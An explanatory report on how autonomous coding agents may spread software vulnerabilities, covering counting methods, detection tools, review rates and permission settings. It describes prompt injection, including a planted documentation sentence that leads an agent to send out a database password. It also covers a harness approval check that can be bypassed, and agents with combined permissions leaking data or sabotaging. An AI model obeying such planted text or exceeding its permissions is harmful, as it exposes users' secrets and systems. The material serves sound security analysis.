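# Autonomous AI coding and the spread of software vulnerabilities

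## Coding agents, attack surface and how vulnerabilities are counted

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a code base, edit files and run commands over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Agents write a growing share of new software, and the people who request it often read little of the code. This worries security researchers for two reasons. The code may contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker read, change or disrupt something they should not. The agent also has permissions on somebody's computer, so an attacker who can steer it gains the same access.

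Published rates of vulnerable AI code differ enormously. Much of the spread comes from what researchers counted and how they looked for it.

### From code completion to live credentials

With early coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, a developer typed the start of a function, the model proposed the next lines, and the developer kept or rejected them. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) call this AI-assisted programming, in which developers remain responsible for the design, the implementation decisions and the review.

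A coding agent carries out a whole code change by working in a loop, which Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. The agent calls a tool to open a file or run a command, the output is added to the text the model is working from, and the model picks its next action. It can build the program, read the compiler's errors and try again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. When the work is done, the agent usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can review before merging it into the code base. By then the agent has chosen which files to change, which existing code to imitate and which outside libraries to add. The person still chooses the task and decides whether to merge the change, but the value of that decision depends on how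 carefully they read the code.

In vibe coding, a person builds an application by describing it to an agent and accepts the code largely unread. The agent then also chooses the architecture, including how users log in, where passwords are stored and which requests the server trusts. The user may not know the agent made these decisions, because a page with a missing access check looks the same on screen as one with a working check.

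Some agents also hold live credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to real systems such as a cloud account or a customer database. These agents decide when to act on a running system, and their mistakes take effect immediately, without a merge or release first. Such agents may do damage without writing any lasting code.

Autonomy is the share of decisions and actions that an agent takes without a person approving each one. It depends partly on configuration, because the same model can run in a harness that requires approval for every command or in one that requires none.

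### Three places where flaws arise

Suppose a small charity asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets volunteers upload a profile picture to its website. Security problems can come from the code the agent writes, the agent's own software, or the outside material the agent reads.

The agent writes a function that saves each file in a public folder under the name the volunteer gave it. It tests the function with a photograph, which appears on the page, but the function never checks that the file is a picture. A stranger registers, uploads a small program named `photo.php` and opens its address in a browser. The server runs the program, which lets the stranger run commands on the charity's machine. MITRE's *CWE-434*, the catalogue entry for this type of flaw, describes nearly the same attack and recommends accepting only a few file extensions, renaming every file, and storing uploads outside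 the folder that the web server exposes.

**The agent's own software.** The harness asks for approval before running most commands, but not for a short list of harmless ones, such as the command that displays an image's size. If it checks only the first word, a command that starts with a harmless word and goes on to delete a folder also runs without approval. This vulnerability would exist on the machine of everyone who installed the same harness, even if the charity's website had no flaws.

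Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a coding agent working on a charity's software needs to resize pictures, so it looks up a free library and reads the documentation page. An attacker has planted a sentence there telling AI agents to complete the installation by sending the project's configuration file to a certain address. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the password to the charity's database.

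The three can combine. An attacker might use the planted sentence to tell the agent to leave out the file check, and the loose approval rule might let the theft go unnoticed.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can supply input to it or reach its functions. The upload form adds one such point to the website. The agent adds many more during development, because any web page, bug report or library description it reads can contain text from a stranger. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, keeps a separate list of the top ten risks for AI agents, including goal hijacking and tool misuse (Tenable, 2025).

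### Catalogues and grades

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of types of flaw. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, and a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm. CWE-434 is a type of weakness, and the vulnerability in the charity's upload page is one instance of it.

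A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry for one specific vulnerability in one specific product. Maintainers often publish a security advisory for the same vulnerability. Organisations that issue CVE numbers follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), and several of those rules matter for AI-written code. Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers. Products share a number if they share the same vulnerable code, and otherwise should get one each. Vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available should get none.

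A bug in a popular library counts once, however many websites include it. If agents write the same mistake in a thousand unrelated projects, the rules would allow a thousand records. But each flaw gets a record only if someone finds it, intends to disclose it and reports it to an organisation whose scope covers it. That will rarely happen for one-off applications, and in-house tools fall outside the system.

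Severity is a grade for how much damage a vulnerability allows and how easily an attacker can exploit it. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) applies it to published CVE records. For the current versions of CVSS, NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* defines low as 0.1 to 3.9, medium as 4.0 to 6.9, high as 7.0 to 8.9 and critical as 9.0 or more. NVD warns that the score does not measure risk, and a critical flaw on a site that nobody attacks may never hurt anyone. When a vendor withholds all details, NVD assumes the worst and scores the flaw 10. Not all researchers use CVSS. Deng and colleagues graded their findings by OWASP's risk-rating criteria, so their "high" is not equivalent to NVD's.

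OWASP is best known for its Top 10 list of web risks. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) groups 248 CWEs into ten categories, using data from more than 2.8 million applications and a survey of practitioners to cover risks that testing tends to miss. Broken access control, where a user can reach data or functions meant for somebody else, ranks first. Security misconfiguration and software supply chain failures follow, and injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command, is fifth. MITRE's Top 25 is instead based on CVE records, 39,080 of them for 2025, and ranks cross-site scripting first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). OWASP includes cross-site scripting, which makes a page run an attacker's code in another visitor's browser, under injection.

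### Ways of detecting a flaw

Static analysis tools check source code for risky patterns without running it. The simplest method, pattern matching, searches for suspicious text, such as any call that saves an uploaded file. It therefore flags the safe version of the charity's function along with the dangerous one, and it misses any danger for which nobody wrote a pattern. More elaborate tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep also trace data through the program, from where an outsider supplies it to where it could do harm.

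Tracing does not eliminate false alarms. In a typical example from *QASecClaw* (2026), a tool reports SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input, even though the program passes the input to the database in a safe form. Studies cited in *Memoir* (2026) found that false alarms often make up more than half of all reports on real projects. Tools for the programming language Rust do worse, with false alarms averaging 80.3% of reports in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026). At least five of those tools also missed more than 94% of 320 known vulnerabilities. Until someone shows that an attacker can exploit a static finding, it is best called a security smell, a code pattern that often occurs with a vulnerability.

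*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) shows how badly vulnerability counts from static analyzers can mislead. Reviewers at Technische Universität Clausthal read 1,080 code samples by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and checked each for the one CWE that its task was likely to elicit. They judged 39% vulnerable. Semgrep flagged 40%, but only 52% of its roughly 430 flags were right, and it found only 54% of the vulnerable samples. The totals nearly matched because its false alarms, about 205, happened to offset the nearly 200 vulnerable samples it missed. CodeQL flagged half as many samples as Semgrep; 67% of its flags were right, but it found only 34% of the vulnerable samples.

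Scanner accuracy also depends on the code and the auditor's standard. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a manual review upheld 82% of CodeQL's flags and 74% of Semgrep's.

An exploit test attacks the running program and records whether the attack works. Sun and colleagues use black-box exploits, which send hostile requests and check for leaked records or files, and white-box exploits, which inspect what the program has stored, for instance whether passwords are in readable form. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, so false alarms are rare. But the test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to write, so a program that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

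Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), at Toronto Metropolitan University, compared the two methods in *Beyond Static Guarantees*. They ran 1,355 Python samples through Semgrep and Bandit, another scanner. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano then confirmed working exploits in 83 (12.7%) of the 654 samples in which the scanners found nothing. That rate can't be applied to ordinary code, because most of the confirmed cases came from a deliberately hostile test collection. The same model also both proposed and verified the flaws, and for weak random-number generators, "exploiting" the flaw often meant little more than showing that the generator was weak. The best detection method also depends on the flaw. The agent suspected unrestricted file upload, the charity's flaw, in some samples but never managed to exploit it, while MITRE rates static analysis and manual review as highly effective against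 it.

The choice of detection method can even change whether AI or human code looks worse. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,918 C++ solutions to programming-contest tasks, some written by humans and the rest by three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B). One static scanner flagged the two groups at similar rates. Among programs that compiled, 9.3% of the AI ones and 2.6% of the human ones failed when run with instruments that report memory and arithmetic errors. But a model checker, which searches mathematically for any input that breaks a program, faulted 60.1% of the human programs and 56.9% of the AI ones among those on which it reached a verdict. Many of the breaking inputs it found are ruled out by the task. The models are small by current standards and contest code is unlike a web application, so the result is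 more informative about detectors than about today's agents.

Expert audit is the only one of these methods that works well for flaws that depend on what the software is supposed to allow. For example, whether a volunteer may replace another volunteer's picture depends on the charity's rules and can't be determined from patterns in the code. But auditors are slow and find mainly what they look for. They also disagree on borderline cases, so careful studies have two people judge the same cases. AI auditors read faster but over-report. Deng and colleagues began with 2,125 distinct suspicions from AI auditors and kept 1,186 after automated probes and review by two people. To check for missed flaws, they had outside researchers audit 20 of the applications blind, and those researchers found nothing new.

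Static analysis still dominates the literature because it is fast. In the Toronto study, the scanners took 77 seconds to process the whole collection, while the AI stages took more than 28 hours.

### Why the unit of counting changes the rate

Take a code base with 0.5 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. A 10,000-line application then has five on average, although most of its files are clean. If flaws fall independently of one another, a unit with an average of λ flaws has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−λ), and the same code yields all of these figures:

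| Unit | Lines | Average flaws | Units with at least one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 100 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Pull request | 200 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Thousand lines | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Application | 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

"One pull request in ten is vulnerable" and "virtually every application is vulnerable" can both be true of the same software. Real flaws cluster in some applications, so the actual shares are somewhat lower than those in the right-hand column. Deng and colleagues found an average of 5.93 flaws per application. At that average, the formula predicts that 99.7% of applications have at least one flaw, but the actual share was 91%.

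The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. In the same data, applications of up to 5,000 lines had 2.13 vulnerabilities each, and those above 20,000 lines had 12.38. Per thousand lines, the small applications had 0.85 and the large ones had 0.22. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular application needs the count per application, while the rate per thousand lines suits a comparison of how carefully different code was written.

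Rates per task are harder to convert. Benchmark designers pick tasks where mistakes are easy to make, so the 39% that Firouzi and Ghafari found applies to those tasks, and most lines of an ordinary program offer no such opportunity for error. Broken programs complicate the conversion further, because Sun and colleagues report the share of attempts that both work and resist every exploit. If 60 of 100 attempts work and 45 of those are also secure, the score is 45%. Of the other 55 attempts, 40 do not work and 15 work but are vulnerable, so the vulnerable share of working programs is 25%.

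Vulnerability counts also depend on what is treated as one flaw. If a coding agent pastes the same vulnerable upload function into three pages, a scanner lists three findings, while a human tester probably writes down one. OWASP avoids this problem by counting the applications that have at least one instance of a given weakness, so an application with four instances counts the same as one with 4,000.

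Vulnerability counts also depend on when the code is measured. The introduction rate is the share of code changes that contain a new vulnerability, and the catch rate is the share of new vulnerabilities that someone finds and fixes before release. Benchmarks measure the agent's code before anyone reviews it. An audit of live applications counts only the vulnerabilities that remain after any review, so it cannot separate the two rates. Five remaining flaws could mean that the agent wrote five and nobody reviewed the code, or that it wrote fifty and reviewers caught forty-five.

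## Why more autonomy is expected to spread vulnerabilities

The basic argument is arithmetic, and it combines the introduction rate and the catch rate with the number of changes:

vulnerabilities released = number of changes × introduction rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a hypothetical company, programmers make 1,000 changes a year. If 5% of the changes contain a new vulnerability and reviewers catch 60% of those, the programmers introduce 50 vulnerabilities and 20 reach users. The company then adopts coding agents and makes 4,000 changes a year. The agents introduce vulnerabilities less often, in 3% of changes, but the reviewers have four times as much to read and catch only 40%. Now 120 vulnerabilities are introduced and 72 reach users. To get back to 20 at the same volume, either the agents would have to introduce vulnerabilities in only about 0.8% of changes or the reviewers would have to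 catch about 83% of the vulnerabilities, with the other rate unchanged.

So the average change can become safer while users receive more vulnerabilities. Even when review is good, a small lapse can also let many more flaws through. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, the number of flaws released doubles.

The formula simplifies by counting each flawed change as one vulnerability and giving a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one. It also covers only new code, so it leaves out both flaws in older code and attacks that misuse an agent's permissions without changing any code.

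### Who holds the expectation

Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) made many of these arguments before agents were common, in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. They worried that insecure AI code would enter products without proper review, that models with broad permissions would give attackers a way in, and that flawed AI code would end up in the training data of later models. They expected large, well-funded organisations to cope better than small ones.

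CSET also tested early 2024 versions of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on 67 requests designed to elicit mistakes in the programming language C. A model checker found bugs in almost half of the resulting programs. Those models are now obsolete and the requests were never meant to resemble ordinary work, so the figure doesn't measure how often today's models introduce bugs in practice, but the reasoning for expecting more autonomy to spread vulnerabilities doesn't depend on it.

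Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the latest broad assessment in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts. They write that coding agents' mistakes can introduce vulnerabilities, and that agents' failures can do more harm than chatbots' failures because people have fewer chances to intervene. But they do not predict that the total number of vulnerabilities will rise. They note that AI systems have generally become more reliable, and they are uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

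### More changes, less review

Volume rose only modestly when AI tools were mainly used for code completion. Ji and colleagues cite randomised trials at three organisations in which developers with GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks. If the invented company made 26% more changes and all else stayed the same, it would release 25 flaws instead of 20. Agents could raise the volume much further, since they need a person only to set the task and accept the result. They also let people who cannot program produce whole applications.

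Ji and colleagues doubted that the introduction rate would fall fast enough to compensate, because developers mostly trained and compared models on whether their code worked. HumanEval, the best-known test at the time, consists of 164 Python problems and does not test security. They also cited a 2023 study in which Meta found that models with better coding skills were more likely to write insecure code. Meta compared models up to GPT-4, so its finding is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is a reason not to assume that security improves automatically with skill.

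The share of flaws that reviewers catch may fall because they have more code to read. Misplaced trust in AI code could lower it further. In a 2023 industry survey that CSET cites, 76% of 537 technology workers and managers considered AI code more secure than human code. Companies may also cut the developers who review code. Those developers often install security patches and update outside libraries too, so cutting them would leave some old flaws unfixed for longer.

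### Decisions that nobody specified

A short request leaves most of the design open. When the charity asks for profile pictures, it doesn't mention which file types to accept, whether one volunteer may replace another's picture, or who can see the pictures of people who have left. A programmer given the same request might ask about these details, while an agent may decide them without asking.

This affects both rates in the formula. The agent introduces more flaws because it has to guess at rules that only the charity knows. Reviewers catch fewer because they compare the code with the request, and those rules aren't in the request. Tests that only check whether the feature works will pass despite the flaws.

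If this premise is right, spelling out the security requirement should help. An early experiment partly supports the premise. Ji and colleagues report that researchers had ChatGPT write 21 programs in 2023, and only five were secure at first. Seven more became secure after the researchers specifically prompted the model to correct them. The other nine stayed insecure, so missing instructions were not the whole problem.

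The damage from these hidden decisions depends on who would otherwise have made them. An agent may make worse choices than an experienced security engineer but better ones than a hurried beginner. If nobody would have built an application without AI, every flaw in it adds to the total number of flaws in software.

### One model, many products

If thousands of companies use the same model to write code, their software may contain the same mistakes. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same base model or with the same tools may fail in the same way. They add that evidence of this from deployed systems is still limited.

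For example, AI models sometimes invent the names of packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that a program downloads and uses. Ji and colleagues describe a test in which the security firm Vulcan Cyber asked ChatGPT common programming questions. More than 40 of its 201 answers about Node.js and more than 80 of its 227 answers about Python included at least one package that did not exist. In a follow-up study, some of the invented names recurred across questions and across models. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for people to download it.

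Shared mistakes don't necessarily increase the average number of flaws. Suppose that each of 1,000 products has a 1% chance of containing a particular flaw. If the chances are independent, about ten products will have it. If every product copies its decision from the same model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 have the flaw and a 99% chance that none do. The average is ten in both cases, but in the second, if the flaw is present, an attacker might be able to use one exploit against all 1,000 products.

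Autonomous coding also makes flaws harder to repair. When a popular library has a flaw, its maintainers can fix it once and send everyone the update. If a model writes the same mistake into a thousand separate programs, each one has to be repaired individually. The model's developer can train the mistake out of the next version, but that only helps code written afterwards.

Human programmers also share mistakes, because they learn from the same tutorials and copy the same forum answers. The premise therefore holds only if AI-written code is more uniform than human code already was, and the package names don't show that it is.

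### Small risks over long runs

An agent may take hundreds or thousands of steps on one task. If each step has a probability p of causing a security problem, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one problem in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has a 0.1% chance of a problem, the chance of at least one problem is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep it below 5% over 1,000 steps, the chance per step would have to be about 0.005%, or one problem in 20,000 steps.

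These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. If nine runs in ten carried no risk and each step in the tenth had a 1% chance of causing a problem, the average would still be 0.1% per step, but only about 10% of 1,000-step runs would go wrong instead of 63%. Those runs would have about ten problems each. Real work could easily follow this pattern, since an agent with access to a live customer database can do harm at many points, while one that edits documentation can do little.

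Other departures from independence raise the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that agents fail more often on longer tasks, partly because they lose track of their progress. If p doubles halfway through a 1,000-step run, the 63% becomes 78%. However, an agent that runs tests and rereads its own work may undo a mistake before anyone is exposed to it, and the formula still counts that run as a failure.

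Better agents make fewer mistakes per step, but people then give them longer tasks. If the chance of a mistake at each step halves and the number of steps doubles, the risk per run hardly changes. The risk per unit of work still falls, because each run completes twice as many steps.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Agents can also leak data without writing flawed code. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a dangerous combination of three abilities: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The theft of the charity's database password depended on all three. Such attacks work because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions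 from the attacker's.

This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the abilities, but people grant all of them because each looks harmless by itself. Willison's example is a tool that connects agents to GitHub, the site where many developers store their code. Through this tool, an agent could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, open the user's private projects, and publish pull requests containing what it found there. Coding agents often have all these abilities by default, because they read documentation from the web, work in folders that contain passwords, and run commands that connect to the internet. Users give them more by installing tools from different suppliers, none of whom controls the full set.

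Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has since widened the idea into a design rule for agents that may encounter prompt injection. As Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* summarises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Because the rule includes changing things, it covers sabotage as well as theft.

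A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "safe", but not every pair is. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and publishes updates to a free library may hold no secrets. An attacker could still get it to put malicious code into the library, and the code would then reach everyone who installs the update. The rule prevents this only if whoever applies it counts the ability to publish as access to a sensitive system.

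Ordinary access control offers limited protection against a hijacked agent, because it mainly checks whether a password or key is valid, and the agent's credentials are. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check on whose behalf an agent is acting and whether the action falls within its task.

The independence assumption suits accidents better than attacks. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his later posts, Willison argues that a defence which stops 99% of attacks fails in practice because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Once they find an attack that works, they can reuse it on every agent with the same weakness. He therefore prefers fixed restrictions on sending data out, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode of June 2026, to defences that rely on a model's judgement.

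Willison also predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In August he said he would be glad to be proved wrong. By then Anthropic had published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the same protection could stop an agent from installing a malicious package recommended in the project's instructions.

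### The case that AI will make software safer

AI could also improve every term in the formula that it could worsen. If the invented company's agents introduced flaws in 1% of changes and its reviewers caught 80% of them, the company would release 8 vulnerabilities in 4,000 changes, fewer than half as many as before it used agents.

The rate at which agents introduce vulnerabilities could fall because a model's developer can correct a recurring mistake for all users at once by releasing a new version. Teaching millions of programmers to check uploaded files, by contrast, takes years. Because users share the same model, good practice would spread as widely as mistakes do. Agents can also write the security tests that busy programmers skip.

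AI reviewers could catch a larger share of vulnerabilities because they don't get tired and can read every change. Human approval can be a weak safeguard. Willison reports that Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces routine human approval with automatic checks, would have blocked 89%.

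Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and recognising a dangerous command is a different task from noticing a missing access check in a large change. But the result undermines the assumption that removing human review must lower the share of problems caught, because a person who approves everything adds delay and very little security.

An AI reviewer helps less if it has the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of flaws. Together they catch 84% if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they miss the same flaws. This makes it risky for the same model to write the code and be its only reviewer.

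AI can also remove old flaws that people wrote, and the release formula doesn't include this. If the company released 72 new vulnerabilities in a year but used AI to find and fix 100 old ones, its software would end the year with 28 fewer. Defenders have advantages because they have the source code, they can search it before release, and a good fix stays in place. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals to go further and have AI rewrite large code bases to make them more secure.

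Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that developers will eventually build AI vulnerability discovery into their daily work and that code will become harder to exploit than it has ever been. But he calls the transition a "critical window of risk" because attackers can use the same AI abilities on software that nobody has hardened yet. Google sells tools and services for this transition, so it has a commercial interest in both the prediction and the warning.

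DeSouza bases his warning on several problems. Finding more flaws does not mean they will be fixed, because most organisations were already unable to fix every vulnerability they knew about. Attackers now often exploit a flaw almost as soon as it becomes public. They can also use AI to chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, so low-severity flaws matter more than their ratings suggest. The agents that companies deploy are also new targets. If deSouza is right about both stages, reports of flaws in well-maintained older software should first surge and then decline as fewer flaws remain to be found.

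The benefits may also not reach the software that needs them most. Suppose 3% of the company's 4,000 changes still introduce a vulnerability, and AI review catches 95% of the vulnerabilities in 3,600 of those changes, while the other 400 get no review. About 17 vulnerabilities would reach users, fewer than the original 20, but 12 of them would come from the 400 unreviewed changes. Software as a whole could follow this pattern, with large companies becoming safer while small applications without a maintainer accumulate flaws. Ji and colleagues' expectation about large and small organisations would then be correct even if the total number of vulnerabilities fell.

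### What would count for or against each premise

The share of flaws that reviewers catch is especially hard to observe, because a flaw that a reviewer removes usually leaves no public record. Researchers can estimate it by planting known flaws and counting how many the reviewers find. Testing the other premises requires different comparisons.

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
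|---|---|---|
| Agents increase the number of changes | Teams with agents release more changes, and more new applications appear | Agents mostly make changes that people would have made anyway |
| The introduction rate does not fall enough | Newer models write about as many flaws as older ones on the same tasks | The rate on everyday work falls faster than volume grows |
| The catch rate falls | Reviewers find a smaller share of planted flaws as volume rises | AI reviewers find a larger share than people did, including broken access rules |
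| Agents make unspecified design decisions badly | Flaws cluster where the request was silent, and become rarer when the user spells out the rule | Flaws are just as common where the user did spell out the rule |
| Products share a model's mistakes | Unrelated products built with one model have the same flaw more often than human-written products do | Flaws vary as much as they do in human-written code |
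| Risk accumulates over long runs | For similar tasks, the share of runs that end in harm keeps rising with length | The share levels off early, or agents undo most of their own mistakes |
| Permissions are dangerous in combination | Attacks succeed against agents with all three abilities and fail when one is missing | Agents with all three withstand attackers who keep adapting their attempts |

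## How much people delegate and how much they check

Two of the premises are that people give agents more autonomy and that they check the results less. There is good evidence for the first. The evidence for the second depends on the kind of checking, because companies can log whether a user approved a command but rarely know whether anyone read the code.

### How many developers use agents, and for how much of their code

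The broadest figures on use come from *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers that JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, ran between May and July 2026. Of these developers, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted the answers so that people familiar with its products would not count too heavily. It also sells coding agents, but the survey does little to promote them, since only about 9% of developers used its AI products.

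Use of AI coding tools has grown quickly. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which a quarter of professional developers used agents at least weekly. JetBrains (2026) reports that in January 2026, 74% had adopted specialised AI tools of any kind, including simple code completion. The surveys differ in sample and wording, but those differences probably don't fully explain a rise this large.

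Daily use is a poor measure of autonomy. A developer who has an agent rename a variable and then reads the result counts the same as one who merges whole features without reading them. The survey also leaves out people who are not professional developers, and they may do much of the vibe coding.

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a second report on the same survey, measures delegation more directly. On average, developers said that agents had written 47% of their previous month's code in full, and that they had written 38% with some AI assistance and 27% without any. The shares add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Scaled down to 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. Some 22% of developers said agents had written more than 80% of their code. Senior developers, who are best able to review code, were more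 likely than juniors to be in that group.

These figures are developers' recollections, and the average gives every developer equal weight. If one developer writes 1,000 lines by hand and another has an agent write 9,000, the average share of agent-written code per developer is 50%, even though agents wrote 90% of the code.

Companies usually report figures for all of their code. In *Cloud Next ‘26* (April 2026), Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the figure for 2024 at 25%.

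Google's 75% is the share of code generated by AI, but Sun and colleagues cite it as the share generated by agents. Pichai added that the company was "now shifting" to agentic workflows, so the figure probably includes code from completion tools, which an engineer accepts a few lines at a time. Google did not explain how it measured the figure, including whether it counted lines or changes, or how much an engineer could rewrite before the code stopped counting as AI-generated. Engineers accepted responsibility for the code when they approved it, but they may not have read it closely.

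### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how much work people could hand over to a model at once. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

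The 27 hours are human working time, so the agent may finish much sooner. It succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. The figure is uncertain because METR has to estimate how long people take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the newest tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

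Time horizons are also an uneven measure of AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

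For security, the main limitation is how METR judges an agent's success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Automatic scoring can easily overlook a missing access check. Agents also remain weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

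Horizons in real work may be far shorter than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and his comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements. But even a much shorter horizon would let people delegate work that takes some time to review.

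### How often people approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. It measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The growth was therefore confined to a small fraction of turns. Running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a better model may do the same work faster.

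Approval settings are more direct evidence of how much people delegate. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

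That may be right, but the interruption figures don't prove it. A turn without approval requests can contain many more actions, so interrupting 9% of turns might mean fewer interruptions per action. People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason is much evidence of whether they were looking for security problems. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

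People supervised agents less often on more complex tasks. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications without access to any review that happened later in a customer's own systems.

By summer 2026, many Claude Code users had switched off part of the approval system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow more than they appear to, because permission to run Python is in practice permission to run almost anything. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription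 plans, which gave Claude Code more autonomy for many users at once. Auto mode replaces routine approval with automatic checks.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they evidently do object when they disagree about what to build.

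Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is better evidence that approval becomes a reflex. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this decline may be a selection effect, because people who click through quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

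### How carefully people read the code

Refusing an agent's command may prevent a deletion or a leaked password, but it won't prevent a flaw in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Somebody has to read or test the change to find that flaw.

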